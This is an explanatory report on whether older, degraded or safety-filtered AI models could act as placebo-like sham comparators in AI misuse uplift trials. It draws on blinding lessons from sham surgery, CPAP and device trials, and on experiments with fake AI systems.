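# Degraded, Older or Safety-Filtered Models as Sham AI Tools in Misuse Experiments

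## What is a sham AI tool, and what would it control for?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Most are randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the assignment. Much of the interest in these studies concerns misuse, such as whether a chatbot would help an untrained person do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

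Uplift is measured relative to what the comparison group has. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, cites a definition that compares the model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". In misuse research, the comparison group is usually an internet-only control, whose members may search the web but may not use AI models.

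A sham AI tool would be a comparator that looks like the model under test, and that researchers present in the same way, but that lacks the help the study sets out to measure. It might be an older model, a version that refuses dangerous requests, or a model whose answers researchers have deliberately made less useful. The idea comes from medicine, where patients in the comparison group often take a placebo, an inert pill that looks like the drug. The placebo keeps the trial blind, so patients (and, in stricter trials, the people who assess and analyze the results) do not know who is in which group. Patients who know that they have the real drug may take better care of themselves or stay in the trial longer, whatever the drug does. This is an expectancy effect, a change that comes from what a person believes about the help they received.

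### Who knows what in the usual design

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an unusually careful version of the standard trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic materials. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the web, with firewalls that blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

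Four of the 77 participants with AI access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate in the cell culture task (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a post hoc analysis pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no effect. The models date from mid-2025, so these figures are a poor guide to newer ones, though the study's design is less dated.

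Nearly everyone except the participants was blinded to group assignment. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Two coordinators with no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them. The statisticians wrote their analysis code before they learned which group each participant was in. But the participants knew their group from the first day, and Hong and colleagues call blinding them "infeasible" given the nature of the intervention. Participants could see whether their browser would load a chatbot.

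Blinding the assessors keeps them from favoring one group when they score samples, but it doesn't stop participants from behaving differently because they know which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines for this type of study, lists ways this can happen. Control participants may get discouraged when they learn that they won't get the AI and make less effort, which inflates the apparent uplift ("resentful demoralization"). They may instead work harder to show that they can match the AI group, which reduces the apparent uplift ("compensatory rivalry"). People in the AI group may try harder because they guess that the researchers expect them to do better, or they may enjoy using a new tool for the first few weeks.

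The wet-lab trial offers some evidence against widespread demoralization in its control group. Twelve of the 76 internet-only participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, against 13 of the 77 with AI, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. However, hourly pay and a completion bonus would have kept many people in the trial however they felt. Between week 2 and week 8, the internet-only participants grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI grew less convinced that it was helping. All 153 had also received four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to groups, so the control group had a fair idea of what it was missing. The groups therefore differed in their beliefs about AI as well as in their tools. The difference in beliefs changed over the weeks, and the trial has no arm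 that would show how it affected the scores.

### What practitioners say about controls and blinding

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that blinding participants is often infeasible because people talk to the AI openly and build their work around it. The paper draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running one. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, with a median of 110 participants; seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Without blinding, a measured effect may reflect what users expect of AI as well as what the system can do. Blinding the assessors and analysts is a partial remedy.

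The judgment that blinding is "often infeasible" comes from practice, and it fits comparisons between AI and no AI, where participants would know which they had been given. Telling one chatbot from another is harder, and a sham AI tool relies on that difficulty.

The interviewees found the choice of control group difficult for other reasons too. Some studies allow basic web search, some allow other software, and some provide human experts. One expert observed that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a control group always has some technology and the result always depends on which. Another expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, because patients on placebo can rarely get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Four of the 76 internet-only participants in the wet-lab trial admitted to occasionally using AI. A sham might reduce this kind of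 cheating, because people who think they already have the model have less reason to look for one.

Guideline 14 of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a partial sham, in which the control group gets a "place-holder" interface with the same layout as the treatment group's but with the AI features switched off. Guideline 25 calls for a reasoned choice of control and lists a placebo interface as one option, alongside no tool, an alternative tool and standard practice. Guideline 16 requires researchers to report blinding separately for each role, from participants to analysts, and to state plainly where it was impossible. The place-holder controls for screen layout, which can raise scores by itself. It does not control for participants' beliefs about which group they are in, because anyone who types a question into a disabled chat window finds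 out at once, so a sham that equalizes belief has to answer questions.

### Splitting the effect of access

Some notation makes it clearer what an answering sham would measure. Write Y(tool, belief) for the average score that participants would get with a given tool and a given belief about it. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, use almost the same notation for trials of psychedelic drugs, in which patients can nearly always tell what they have taken. The usual uplift study estimates

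Total = Y(new model, "I have the new model") − Y(internet-only, "I have no AI").

Tool and belief change together here. Adding a sham group, and then adding and subtracting its score, turns the total into a sum of two contrasts:

Total = [Y(new model, "new model") − Y(sham, "new model")] + [Y(sham, "new model") − Y(internet-only, "no AI")].

Suppose that participants score out of 100, with these invented averages:

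| Group | What participants believe they have | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only | No AI | 40 |
| Sham AI tool | The new model | 46 |
| New model | The new model | 60 |

The 20-point total is the sum of a 14-point difference between the new-model and sham groups and a 6-point difference between the sham and internet-only groups. If the sham convinces its users, both AI groups believe the same thing about their tool, so the 14 points come from what the new model does better than the sham.

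The 6 points are harder to interpret. Some may come from expectancy, since people who think they have a powerful assistant may attempt more and give up later. The rest come from residual help, the real assistance that the sham still gives. An older or safety-filtered model can explain a term or tidy up a plan more conveniently than a web search can. Real assistance accounts for all 20 points of the total if the 6 are entirely residual help, and for 14 if they are entirely expectancy. Comparing the three groups cannot show where in that range the true figure lies. It could even be above 20, because belief can also lower scores, for instance when users trust a wrong answer that they would otherwise have checked.

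Adding an arm that receives the same sham, openly labeled as an old or weakened model, would narrow this down. Suppose this group scores 44. Because the tool is the same, the gap between 44 and 46 is the effect of believing that it is the new model. The 4 points between 40 and 44 are roughly the effect of the sham's residual help. This estimate is rough because knowing you have a weak AI is different from knowing you have none, and a discouraging label might lower the score. An arm in which participants believed they had the new model but received no help at all would be cleaner in principle. However, it would require a chatbot that gives no assistance and still passes for the real thing, which is hard to imagine over eight weeks of laboratory work.

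The split also hides an interaction. In *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015) write a patient's outcome as a baseline plus three effects: one from the treatment alone, one from the behavior that goes with believing in it, and one that appears only when the two coincide. Their example is a pill that relieves social anxiety and so lifts depression, but only in patients hopeful enough to go out and meet people. In an uplift study, the equivalent behavior would be continuing to ask follow-up questions or uploading photographs of a failed experiment. Such persistence helps only if the answers are good, and it may depend on the user's confidence in the tool. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

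A fifth group, given the new model under the old model's label, would show the interaction in the invented example. If that group scored 54, the new model's lead over the sham would be 10 points among people with low expectations of their tool (54 against 44) and 14 among people with high expectations (60 against 46). The total of 20 points would then include 4 from residual help, 2 from belief alone, 10 from the new model's advantage when expectations are low, and 4 that require both a good model and a confident user. The 14 points from the simple three-group design include those last 4. Most people would want to credit them to the model, since nobody can get them without it.

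Chassang and colleagues looked for such patterns in six antidepressant trials that had told patients different odds of receiving the drug, from 50% to 70%. Fewer patients dropped out of the trials with higher odds, whether they were on the drug or placebo. With paroxetine, neither the drug nor the higher odds had a detectable effect alone, but together they improved depression scores by 3.4 points on what the paper describes as a 0-to-40 scale. With imipramine, the higher odds alone improved scores by 5.1 points, and there was no interaction with the drug. Chassang and colleagues treat the results as suggestive because the trials differed in their patients as well as their odds. They also mention placebo effects outside medicine, in farming experiments with new seed varieties.

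Their remedy is to vary the odds of treatment on purpose. Researchers first assign people to a high or a low chance of treatment and tell them which, then run an ordinary blind trial within each group. An uplift study could do the same by telling some participants that they have a nine-in-ten chance of getting the new model and others that they have a one-in-ten chance. Participants are told the truth, whereas giving a sham a false label is deception, which requires ethics board approval and a debriefing afterwards under guideline 28 of the 2026 framework. However, participants now believe only that they *may* have the new model, and a user who is unsure may get less out of it. If the masked new-model group scored 57 instead of 60, the two contrasts would add up to 17 and understate the effect of open access. To measure both the split and the usual total, a study has to keep a group that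 knows it has the new model.

With equal groups and the same spread of scores, the number of participants needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting the difference of 14 takes about twice as many people per group as detecting the difference of 20, and detecting the difference of 6 takes about eleven times as many. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the wet-lab trial, wrote in a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and that adding another model for participants already recruited is "straightforward". The software is straightforward to add, but the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and dividing the same 153 people among three groups would have lowered that chance.

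Even a convincingly disguised sham can lower participants' expectations. Loewinger and colleagues distinguish belief about which treatment one has received from expectancy, the hope that it will work. Their example is a comparison of two psychedelics in which patients cannot tell which one they took, but one is unpleasant and leaves them pessimistic. Expectancy then differs between the groups even though the blinding holds. Similarly, a participant with a sham AI tool might never doubt that it is the new model, but find it useless and conclude that AI is no good for this work. The 14 points would then include the effect of that discouragement. In the wet-lab trial, even users of the real models lost some confidence in them between week 2 and week 8, and users of a sham would probably lose it faster.

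### A confound, or part of using AI?

Paskov and colleagues leave open whether researchers should treat expectancy as a confound to minimize or as an integral part of realistic AI use, and the answer changes which of the numbers above matters.

The case for removing the effect of expectations is strongest when the claim is about the model. A developer who reports how much a new model helps, or compares its uplift with that of last year's model in another trial, does not want the figure to depend on how excited the participants were. Loewinger and colleagues note that results driven by hopes may generalize poorly to other times and populations, and public opinion of AI is not stable. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they will use it after some years of practice. Real assistance seems more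 likely than enthusiasm to last over those years.

However, a person who intends harm and has an AI model knows that he has it. If confidence in the model leads him to start a project he would otherwise have thought beyond him, that is an effect of giving people the model, and an estimate that removes it will understate the risk. In the wet-lab trial, a larger proportion of the AI group than of the control group began tasks, which might be due to the models' help or to greater confidence. The distinction matters little for forecasting what happens when people who intend harm get access.

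"Confound" is also the wrong word for expectancy in the strict sense, as Loewinger and colleagues argue. A confounder causes both the treatment and the outcome, but in a randomized trial only chance determines who gets the treatment. Expectancy arises after assignment and is one of the ways access affects the outcome. An unblinded uplift study therefore gives a valid estimate of the total effect of access under its own conditions, but it cannot isolate the part that would remain if expectations were equal.

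For a decision about releasing a model, the total seems the right headline figure, and the sham contrast helps to explain it and to judge how well it applies to other users. But this reasoning covers only the AI group's beliefs. The internet-only participants know that they lost a draw and that others in the study have the AI. Any resentment or rivalry this causes is an artifact of the experiment, and a risk estimate should exclude it, because a would-be attacker without AI has not lost a draw. In the invented example, if people who had never heard of an AI group would have scored 42 with the web alone, the relevant total is 18, not 20. A sham arm cannot isolate those 2 points, because the contrast between sham and internet-only also includes expectancy and residual help. Measuring them would take a second internet-only group that does not know about the AI group. An ethics board would have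 to accept this, and the group could not attend the four hours of AI training before the draw.

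## What do sham surgery and placebo devices teach about a convincing comparator?

A sham can separate a tool's real help from the effect of users' expectations only if users believe the sham is real. Drug researchers can usually achieve this easily with a lookalike pill. It is harder for researchers who test operations and devices, because patients can see a scar, hear a pump or feel a current. Patients have gone weeks or months without being able to tell some of these shams from the real treatment, but with others they noticed a difference at once.

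### Sham operations

For years, arthroscopy was a common treatment for arthritis of the knee. A surgeon inserts a thin tube with a camera and rinses the joint (lavage), sometimes also trimming damaged tissue (débridement). Many patients reported relief, but nobody knew how the operation produced it. In *A controlled trial of arthroscopic surgery for osteoarthritis of the knee* (2002), Bruce Moseley of the Houston Veterans Affairs Medical Center and his colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients to lavage, débridement or placebo surgery. Neither the patients nor their assessors knew which procedure each patient had received.

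*How do pilot and feasibility studies inform randomised placebo-controlled trials in surgery?* describes the ten-patient pilot in which Moseley had rehearsed the sham. The surgeon made three incisions but put no instruments into the knee. He moved the leg about, asked for instruments and splashed saline as if he were rinsing the joint. Afterwards he dictated notes for the hospital chart that did not specify the procedure, and private notes that named it. The one gap in the imitation was that placebo patients received sedation and a local anaesthetic, which are safer than the general anaesthetic and breathing tube that the other patients had.

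*Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, a review, reports that two years after the full trial's operations, average pain on a 0-to-100 scale was 51.6 in the placebo group, 53.7 after lavage and 51.4 after débridement. One surgeon at one hospital did all the operations, so several authors doubted that the result would hold elsewhere, according to *Developing a placebo-controlled trial in surgery*. All three groups improved, so without the sham, researchers would probably have credited the surgery. But the trial had no group that went without an operation, real or sham, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from expectation and how much would have happened anyway. An uplift study that replaced its internet-only control with a sham would have the same limitation.

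The heart trials used a more elaborate sham. Percutaneous coronary intervention widens a narrowed heart artery, usually with a small mesh tube called a stent, to relieve angina, the chest pain that comes with exertion. *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, published in 2017, was the first blinded trial to compare the procedure with a placebo for relieving angina. Doctors first spent six weeks adjusting every patient's medication. *The Placebo-Controlled Effect of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention on Exercise Induced Changes*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that 105 patients then got the procedure and 95 got the placebo. Six weeks later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their exercise time had increased.

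One possible reason was that the medication had left the stents little to improve. A second trial, ORBITA-2, therefore tested stents in 301 patients who had stopped their angina drugs (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023, *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*). Each patient listened to music through headphones during the procedure, and doctors sedated them until they no longer responded to voice or touch. A computer assigned the patient to a stent or to placebo only after this sedation. Placebo patients stayed sedated for at least 15 more minutes. The operator and the research staff in the room never saw the patient again, and the recovery staff did not know the assignment. Both groups went home with the same paperwork and took the same blood-thinning drugs.

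This time the stents helped. After 12 weeks the average symptom score was 2.9 with a stent and 5.6 with placebo (lower is better), and patients had 0.3 and 0.7 episodes of angina a day, respectively. Rajkumar and colleagues asked patients to guess their group and scored the guesses with a Bang index, which for each group runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no better than chance. Before patients left hospital, the index was 0.01 in the stent group and −0.09 in the placebo group. By 12 weeks it had risen to 0.19 and 0.24, so in the placebo group right guesses outnumbered wrong ones by about 24 in every 100 patients. Patients probably guessed from their angina, which they recorded every day on a phone. This is functional unblinding, in which a treatment's effects, or their absence, reveal the group. The index for the medical staff stayed at about zero.

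In the blinded trial by Rajkumar and colleagues, stents added 59.5 seconds to patients' treadmill time. In an unblinded trial three decades earlier, the measured gain from balloon angioplasty, an older and cruder technique, was 96 seconds. The difference gives only a rough idea of the effect of blinding, because the patients and procedures also differed. Treadmill time is a useful outcome to compare with laboratory work because it depends partly on how hard a person tries.

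The fetal-cell trial shows how strongly outcomes can follow belief. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine. Surgeons had reported good results from implanting such cells taken from embryos, but in trials without blinding. In *Transplantation of embryonic dopamine neurons for severe Parkinson's disease* (2001), 20 of 40 patients received the cells. For the other 20, surgeons drilled holes in the skull but did not pierce the membrane around the brain. A year later, patients rated how much they had changed, from −3 to 3. The average was 0.0 with the transplant and −0.4 with the sham, a small difference compared with the spread of about 2 points within each group. Transplant patients aged 60 or under did improve on standard tests of movement, and the new cells had grown in 17 of the 20 patients who received them.

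McRae, Cherin and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Perceived Treatment on Quality of Life and Medical Outcomes*, followed 30 of these patients, 12 with the transplant and 18 with the sham. They found two differences or changes over the year when they compared patients by the operation received, but many when they compared them by the operation patients *thought* they had received, and all of these favored those who believed they had the transplant. Ratings by medical staff who did not know the assignments showed a similar pattern.

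McRae and colleagues conclude that the placebo effect was very strong. However, the trial did not randomly assign the patients' beliefs. A patient who happened to have a good year may have concluded that he had received the cells, in which case the improvement caused the belief. The staff ratings would look the same either way, so they don't show which caused the other. An uplift study that sorted participants by which model they thought they had would have the same problem, because someone whose cell culture is thriving will tend to suspect that the tool is good. To measure the effect of belief, researchers have to vary it themselves, as Chassang and colleagues propose.

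A later analysis of the same trial suggests that the patients were poor judges of their own progress. For *Video Review of Baseline Performance on Global Ratings* (2018), McRae and other colleagues asked the patients to rate their change after a year, then showed them a video of themselves from before the operation and asked again. Ratings rose after the video. When patients were grouped by actual and believed treatment, only those who had the transplant but thought they had the sham showed a clear rise. That group was small, since the trial had only 40 patients. Still, the result fits a disease that changes slowly, because patients can't reliably remember how they were a year ago and so can't easily tell whether an operation has worked.

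### Devices that people can feel

A sham is easiest to build when users cannot sense the real device working. *A novel transcranial photobiomodulation device to address motor signs of Parkinson's disease* tested a helmet that shines light onto the head. The sham helmet looked and operated the same but produced no light. The researchers told its users that it gave off infrared light, which people cannot see, and the users had no sensation to check this against.

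Hearing aids are harder to imitate with a placebo because people buy them for an effect they can hear. Humes, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes*, gave the same high-end aids to 163 older adults who had never worn any. An audiologist fitted the aids for one group, while another group chose ready-programmed pairs themselves, as they might in a shop. The placebo group received the full fitting service, but an audiologist had set their aids to pass sound through with practically no amplification. The volume control on these aids still changed the sound by up to three decibels.

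After six weeks, both groups with working aids reported clearly more benefit than the placebo group and did better on a test of understanding speech. The placebo group still wore its aids for about six hours a day, which was not significantly different from the other groups, and telephoned with problems about as often. Most placebo users had apparently noticed that the aids did little for them, but after the trial 36% were still likely to buy a device that barely amplified anything, compared with 81% of those with audiologist-fitted aids and 55% of those who had chosen their own.

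The placebo hearing aids used by Humes and colleagues also seem to have helped some users. The first 20 placebo users, whose aids had directional microphones that favor sound from the front, improved by 19.1 points on the speech test. Later placebo users, whose microphones picked up sound from all around, improved by 2.8 points. Part of the gap arose because the first users had started with lower scores, but the researchers still stopped using the directional setting. They had removed the amplification but overlooked another feature that seems to help. Pooling both kinds of placebo user raised the placebo group's average improvement to 8.7 points and so reduced the measured advantage of the real aids. A large language model has many more features that might help someone, and nobody has a full list of them.

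The best evidence on a sham that feels different from the real treatment concerns continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), the standard treatment for obstructive sleep apnea. A pump blows air through a mask to keep the sleeper's airway open. *Ethics, consent and blinding* (Djavadkhani, Marshall and colleagues, 2015) describes how to build the sham by adding a resistor between the pump and the tube and enlarging the hole through which the user breathes out. The machine looks and sounds the same, but the pressure at the mask falls below 1 centimeter of water, while treatment needs between 4 and 20. Users can feel that difference, which can't be hidden because the pressure is what treats the disease.

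In their trial, each patient used both machines for two months each, and the researchers did not tell them that one was a placebo. The information sheet described two machines that "will deliver pressure in a different way". None of the patients suspected a placebo, although most preferred the real machine and thought they slept better with it. When the researchers told them the truth at the end, 22 of the 30 (73%) said they could have told which machine was the sham if they had known there was one. They had felt the difference but had no reason to think it meant that one machine was a sham. They answered in hindsight, so the true figure might be lower.

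Larger trials tell patients about the sham, and blinding then works less well. Budhiraja, Kushida and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of randomization, clinic visits, and medical and psychiatric comorbidities*, analyzed a six-month trial in which 558 people used real CPAP and 547 used a sham. In the sham group, 70.0% correctly identified their group, compared with 55.2% of those with the real machine. If everyone made a guess, the Bang indices are 0.40 and 0.10. Many people with a working machine evidently doubted it too, which also weakens the trial because they used CPAP with less confidence than a patient with a prescription would have.

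People who thought they had the real machine used it more than those who thought they had the sham, regardless of which they actually had. After two months, they wore it for 4.91 hours a night, compared with 4.17 for the other group. By six months, the gap had grown to an hour (4.65 against 3.65). The direction of cause is again uncertain, since people who slept well would both use the machine more and trust it more. In an uplift study, participants with a sham might likewise stop consulting it. The experiment would then compare a group that uses AI with a group that mostly searches the web.

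Blinding worked better in a smaller trial. *Success in Blinding to Group Assignment With Sham-CPAP* reports on 23 people who had never been diagnosed with sleep apnea and lived with nobody on treatment for it. After four weeks, ten of the 23 guessed their group wrongly, which is close to chance, though the sample was too small to detect a moderate failure of blinding. These people had little idea what real CPAP feels like, whereas a patient who has used both machines, or has seen one working at home, has something to compare the device with.

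Sham CPAP also affects the disease. In *Mood Predicts Response to Placebo CPAP*, patients on placebo went from an average of 45.2 breathing disturbances an hour to 38.9, and the more distressed among them went from 46.3 to 30.6. The low pressure may have been a weak dose of the treatment. A sham can also do harm. A mask that gives no benefit may still disturb sleep, which would make the real machine look better than it is. Similarly, a sham AI tool that wastes its users' time or misleads them would push their scores below what they would have achieved alone, so the comparison would overstate how much the new model helps.

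A convincing sham is easier to design when what people feel is a side effect of the treatment. Sham acupuncture often uses a blunt needle that retracts into its handle, so the patient feels a prick and sees the needle shorten, but the skin isn't pierced. In transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, the usual sham turns the current on for about half a minute and then fades it out. The real current itches mostly at the start, so the two can feel much alike. Sham coils for magnetic brain stimulation reproduce the clicks of real ones, but imitating the tapping that a real pulse causes on the scalp takes extra equipment. TENS, a pain treatment that sends current through pads on the skin, is harder to fake because, at treatment strength, the tingling lasts as long as the current runs.

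In these examples, a designer can copy the sensation of the treatment and leave out its action. That isn't possible with CPAP or a chatbot. A chatbot helps users by giving good answers, and users also recognize a good chatbot by its answers.

### How much feedback a participant gets

Much of the difference between these trials depends on what participants can learn about whether the treatment is working, and how soon. The ORBITA-2 patients learned nothing during the procedure, and their guesses about their treatment before going home were no better than chance. The blind weakened somewhat over the next 12 weeks, when their symptoms gave them a daily but unreliable signal, since angina comes and goes for many reasons. People with hearing aids got a signal in every conversation and could take the aids out to compare, but they had never worn them before and did not know how much help to expect.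 CPAP users feel the pressure as soon as they put the mask on.

A person using a chatbot gets feedback at every exchange and, unlike any patient in these trials, can test what they have been given. They can ask a question they already know the answer to, ask the same question twice, or ask the model what it is. Misuse experiments have no equivalent of sedation, because an AI model helps people only while they are awake and asking it things.

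Blinding has also been a problem in software trials outside AI. *Two Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Mobile Apps for Agoraphobia* compared an app for agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to escape from, with an app for stress. The researchers could not blind the participants because the apps' names revealed which one they had. They add that neutral names would probably not have helped, since the content would have revealed it too. A general-purpose chatbot avoids this particular problem because both versions would discuss whatever the user brought up.

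A novice using a chatbot can see at once whether an answer is fluent, fast and willing, but has more trouble telling whether it is correct, especially in an unfamiliar field. In the wet-lab trial of Hong and colleagues, the test of advice was often whether a procedure later worked, and a beginner's procedure can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Novices therefore get slow, noisy feedback on substance, as patients do from angina after a heart procedure, and immediate feedback on manner, as patients do from the pressure in a CPAP mask. This suggests that a sham AI tool is most likely to pass as real if it matches the real one in everything a novice can judge and falls short only in what a novice can't. An expert would be much harder to fool, and so would a novice working on code, who can run it to see whether it works.

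Participants who have used other chatbots are harder to convince with a sham. The CPAP researchers could look for people who had never had the treatment, but people in an uplift study have usually tried an AI model, and the wet-lab trial trained all of its participants to use one. This makes them similar to the patients who used both CPAP machines. A study that planned to use a sham could drop the training or give it with the sham itself. Training people on the sham would at least avoid showing them a better model before asking them to believe that a worse one is new.

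A sham is also less necessary in an uplift study than in a surgery or device trial, because the outcomes differ. Patients report their own pain and rate their own change, so belief can alter those outcomes directly. An uplift study usually scores something outside the participant, such as a living cell culture, and assessors who don't know the group assignments can score it. Belief can then affect the result only by changing what participants do, such as how long they persist. Expectancy effects should therefore be smaller than in a pain trial, but the treadmill figures are a reason not to assume they vanish.

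The surgical trials are most useful as a guide to organizing a study, because a convincing sham depends on what the people around the participant know as well as on the tool. Moseley kept the real record of each operation separate from the chart, and Rajkumar and colleagues let nobody who knew a patient's group meet that patient afterwards. By contrast, staff in the trial by Djavadkhani and colleagues believed they definitely knew the treatment at 16 of 282 recorded meetings with patients, and were right at 11 of them. They had a suspicion at another 61 and were right at 44. In an earlier trial, one of the researchers had seen patients reveal their treatment by mentioning the change in pressure, although staff had asked them not to. In an uplift study, the engineer who assigns models to participants should not also run the help desk, and the help desk should expect complaints that reveal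 a participant's group.

Participants can see through even a carefully staged sham. *Critical Aspects of Clinical Trial Design for Novel Cell and Gene Therapies* describes the "elaborate pantomime" that surgeons have to perform when a patient is awake during sham brain surgery, and recommends that trials routinely interview patients to record how well the blinding worked. An AI study would need such a record more than most, since its participants would have weeks to notice that their tool was a sham.

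### Consent to a possible sham

Sham surgery was controversial because it exposes patients to risk without benefiting them. *The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease* describes a 1999 dispute over a planned American trial of fetal-cell transplants. Control patients would have two operations, each involving a metal frame fixed to the head, brain scans, a general anaesthetic, cuts in the skin and a hole drilled part of the way through the skull. Afterwards they would take antibiotics, as well as six months of drugs to suppress their immune systems, even though they had no graft to protect. Opponents argued that researchers could get comparable evidence with less harm by measuring patients before and after a real transplant and comparing them with patients on standard treatment. But that design doesn't control for patients' expectations, which the sham surgery was meant to do.

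When Moseley's results appeared, Sam Horng and Franklin Miller of the US National Institutes of Health defended sham surgery, according to Citeline's *Sham surgery gets a plug*. They wrote that an ethical assessment must count the consequences of not testing surgery rigorously. Americans were spending about $3.25 billion a year on knee arthroscopy. If the operation worked no better than a few cuts in the skin, far more people were taking its risks needlessly than ever would in a trial.

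Researchers usually ask patients to consent to the *chance* of a sham. Before patients join, they are told that some of them will get a sham, what it involves and that nobody will know who got it until the end. Havemann's *Dealing With the Real Risks of Sham Surgery* describes Tom Intili, a man with Parkinson's disease who joined a trial in 2007. The company running it told him that one-third of the patients would go through every step of the operation except the delivery of the medication into the brain. Moseley's patients likewise knew that they might get only the placebo and that it would not help their arthritis. *Placebo in Surgical Research*, an ethical analysis of such trials, reports that 56% of the 324 eligible patients agreed to take part. Ethicists call this authorized deception because the patients have agreed that the surgeon may mislead them about whether they got the real operation.

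Consent of this type has weaknesses. Some ethics committees worry that patients with a worsening disease will hear an offer of cutting-edge treatment when researchers are asking them to be subjects in an experiment, which the Michael J. Fox Foundation's *Ethics of Sham Surgery Controls to Test Novel Parkinson's Disease Interventions* calls a therapeutic misconception. Patients can also forget what they were told. In the exit interviews by Djavadkhani and colleagues, less than six months after patients began, very few remembered what the consent documents had said, and some did not recall any document.

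A sham AI tool poses much less risk to participants than sham surgery does. It doesn't involve drilling into their skulls, and they have no illness that the real tool might have treated. They mostly risk wasted effort and some embarrassment at having been fooled, though bad advice from the sham could also cause harm in a laboratory. An ethics board should find such a study easier to approve than sham surgery, provided someone checks the protocol for that laboratory risk.

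Honest disclosure weakens the blind, especially when participants get plenty of feedback. A sedated patient who knows there is a one-in-three chance of a sham can do nothing with that information, but a chatbot user who knows the same has a reason to start testing the model and may blame every poor answer on the sham, even when the new model gave it. The CPAP trial avoided this problem by telling patients something true but incomplete. Its ethics committee was uneasy and agreed only on condition that the researchers study the effects of withholding the information. The researchers then told each patient the truth in the exit interview, and only one said he felt slightly uncomfortable about it.

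An uplift study could similarly tell participants that it compares several AI models, that the models differ in how useful they are, and that nobody will learn which one they had until the end. If the sham is an ordinary older model, this statement leaves out only the models' names. If researchers have deliberately made the answers worse, it also leaves out something that many participants would want to know before agreeing, and a review board could reasonably require the study to tell them that some versions may give worse answers on purpose.

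## What have experiments with fake or masked AI systems found?

Some researchers have told people that an AI was helping them when there was no AI, and others have hidden a working AI from the doctors it was helping. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguish placebo studies, which compare a fake system with no system to measure the effect of belief, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a fake system with a working one to measure what the system does. Their search of a large computing library found 27 relevant papers, only four of which used a placebo control.

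A placebo study estimates Y(no help, "I have an AI") − Y(no help, "I have no AI"), which is the effect of belief alone. Participants would realize a chatbot was fake if it gave no help, but an AI that supposedly works in the background can give none without being detected. The experiments below used such systems.

### Experiments with no AI at all

Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words, with 45 seconds for each. They told one group that the difficulty would not adapt, and another that the puzzles would get easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. They told the third group that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and pick puzzles to suit their stress level. This group's webcams turned on, and participants could watch the video feed. In fact, everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

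The researchers analyzed data from 255 people after excluding others, most of whom had failed a quiz on what the systems supposedly did. The group with no support solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the group with the error-based system 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%. Chance could easily explain these differences. The webcam story had not clearly raised expectations, so it was a poor test of belief. The error-based story had raised them, and people in that group could have checked it, since an easier word should have followed each run of mistakes. On average, they still leaned towards thinking that the puzzles had adapted to them.

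In a second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam AI and 40 without it, and half started with the AI. This time the story made people expect to do better with the AI. The 75 people analyzed predicted they would solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 either way (61.2% and 60.8%).

This result is not very precise. Kosch and colleagues planned an experiment that could detect a difference of about 3 percentage points, but people's scores varied between the two rounds much more than the team had assumed. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +6 points. In the invented example from the start of this report, belief alone had an effect of 2 points out of 100, which an experiment of this size would almost certainly miss.

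Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected to solve more extra puzzles with the AI tended to solve more extra ones with it (a correlation of 0.28). They count this as partial support for an effect on performance. However, everyone made their second forecast after 40 puzzles of practice, so people who were getting better at the task might have both expected more from the second round and done better in it, whichever round had the AI.

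Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a difference in performance. In their laboratory, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to say which of two letters it was. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress. Each person did 200 trials with the AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive", though there was never any AI. Half the participants read that the system was reliable and improved performance, and the other half read that it was unreliable, worsened performance and raised stress.

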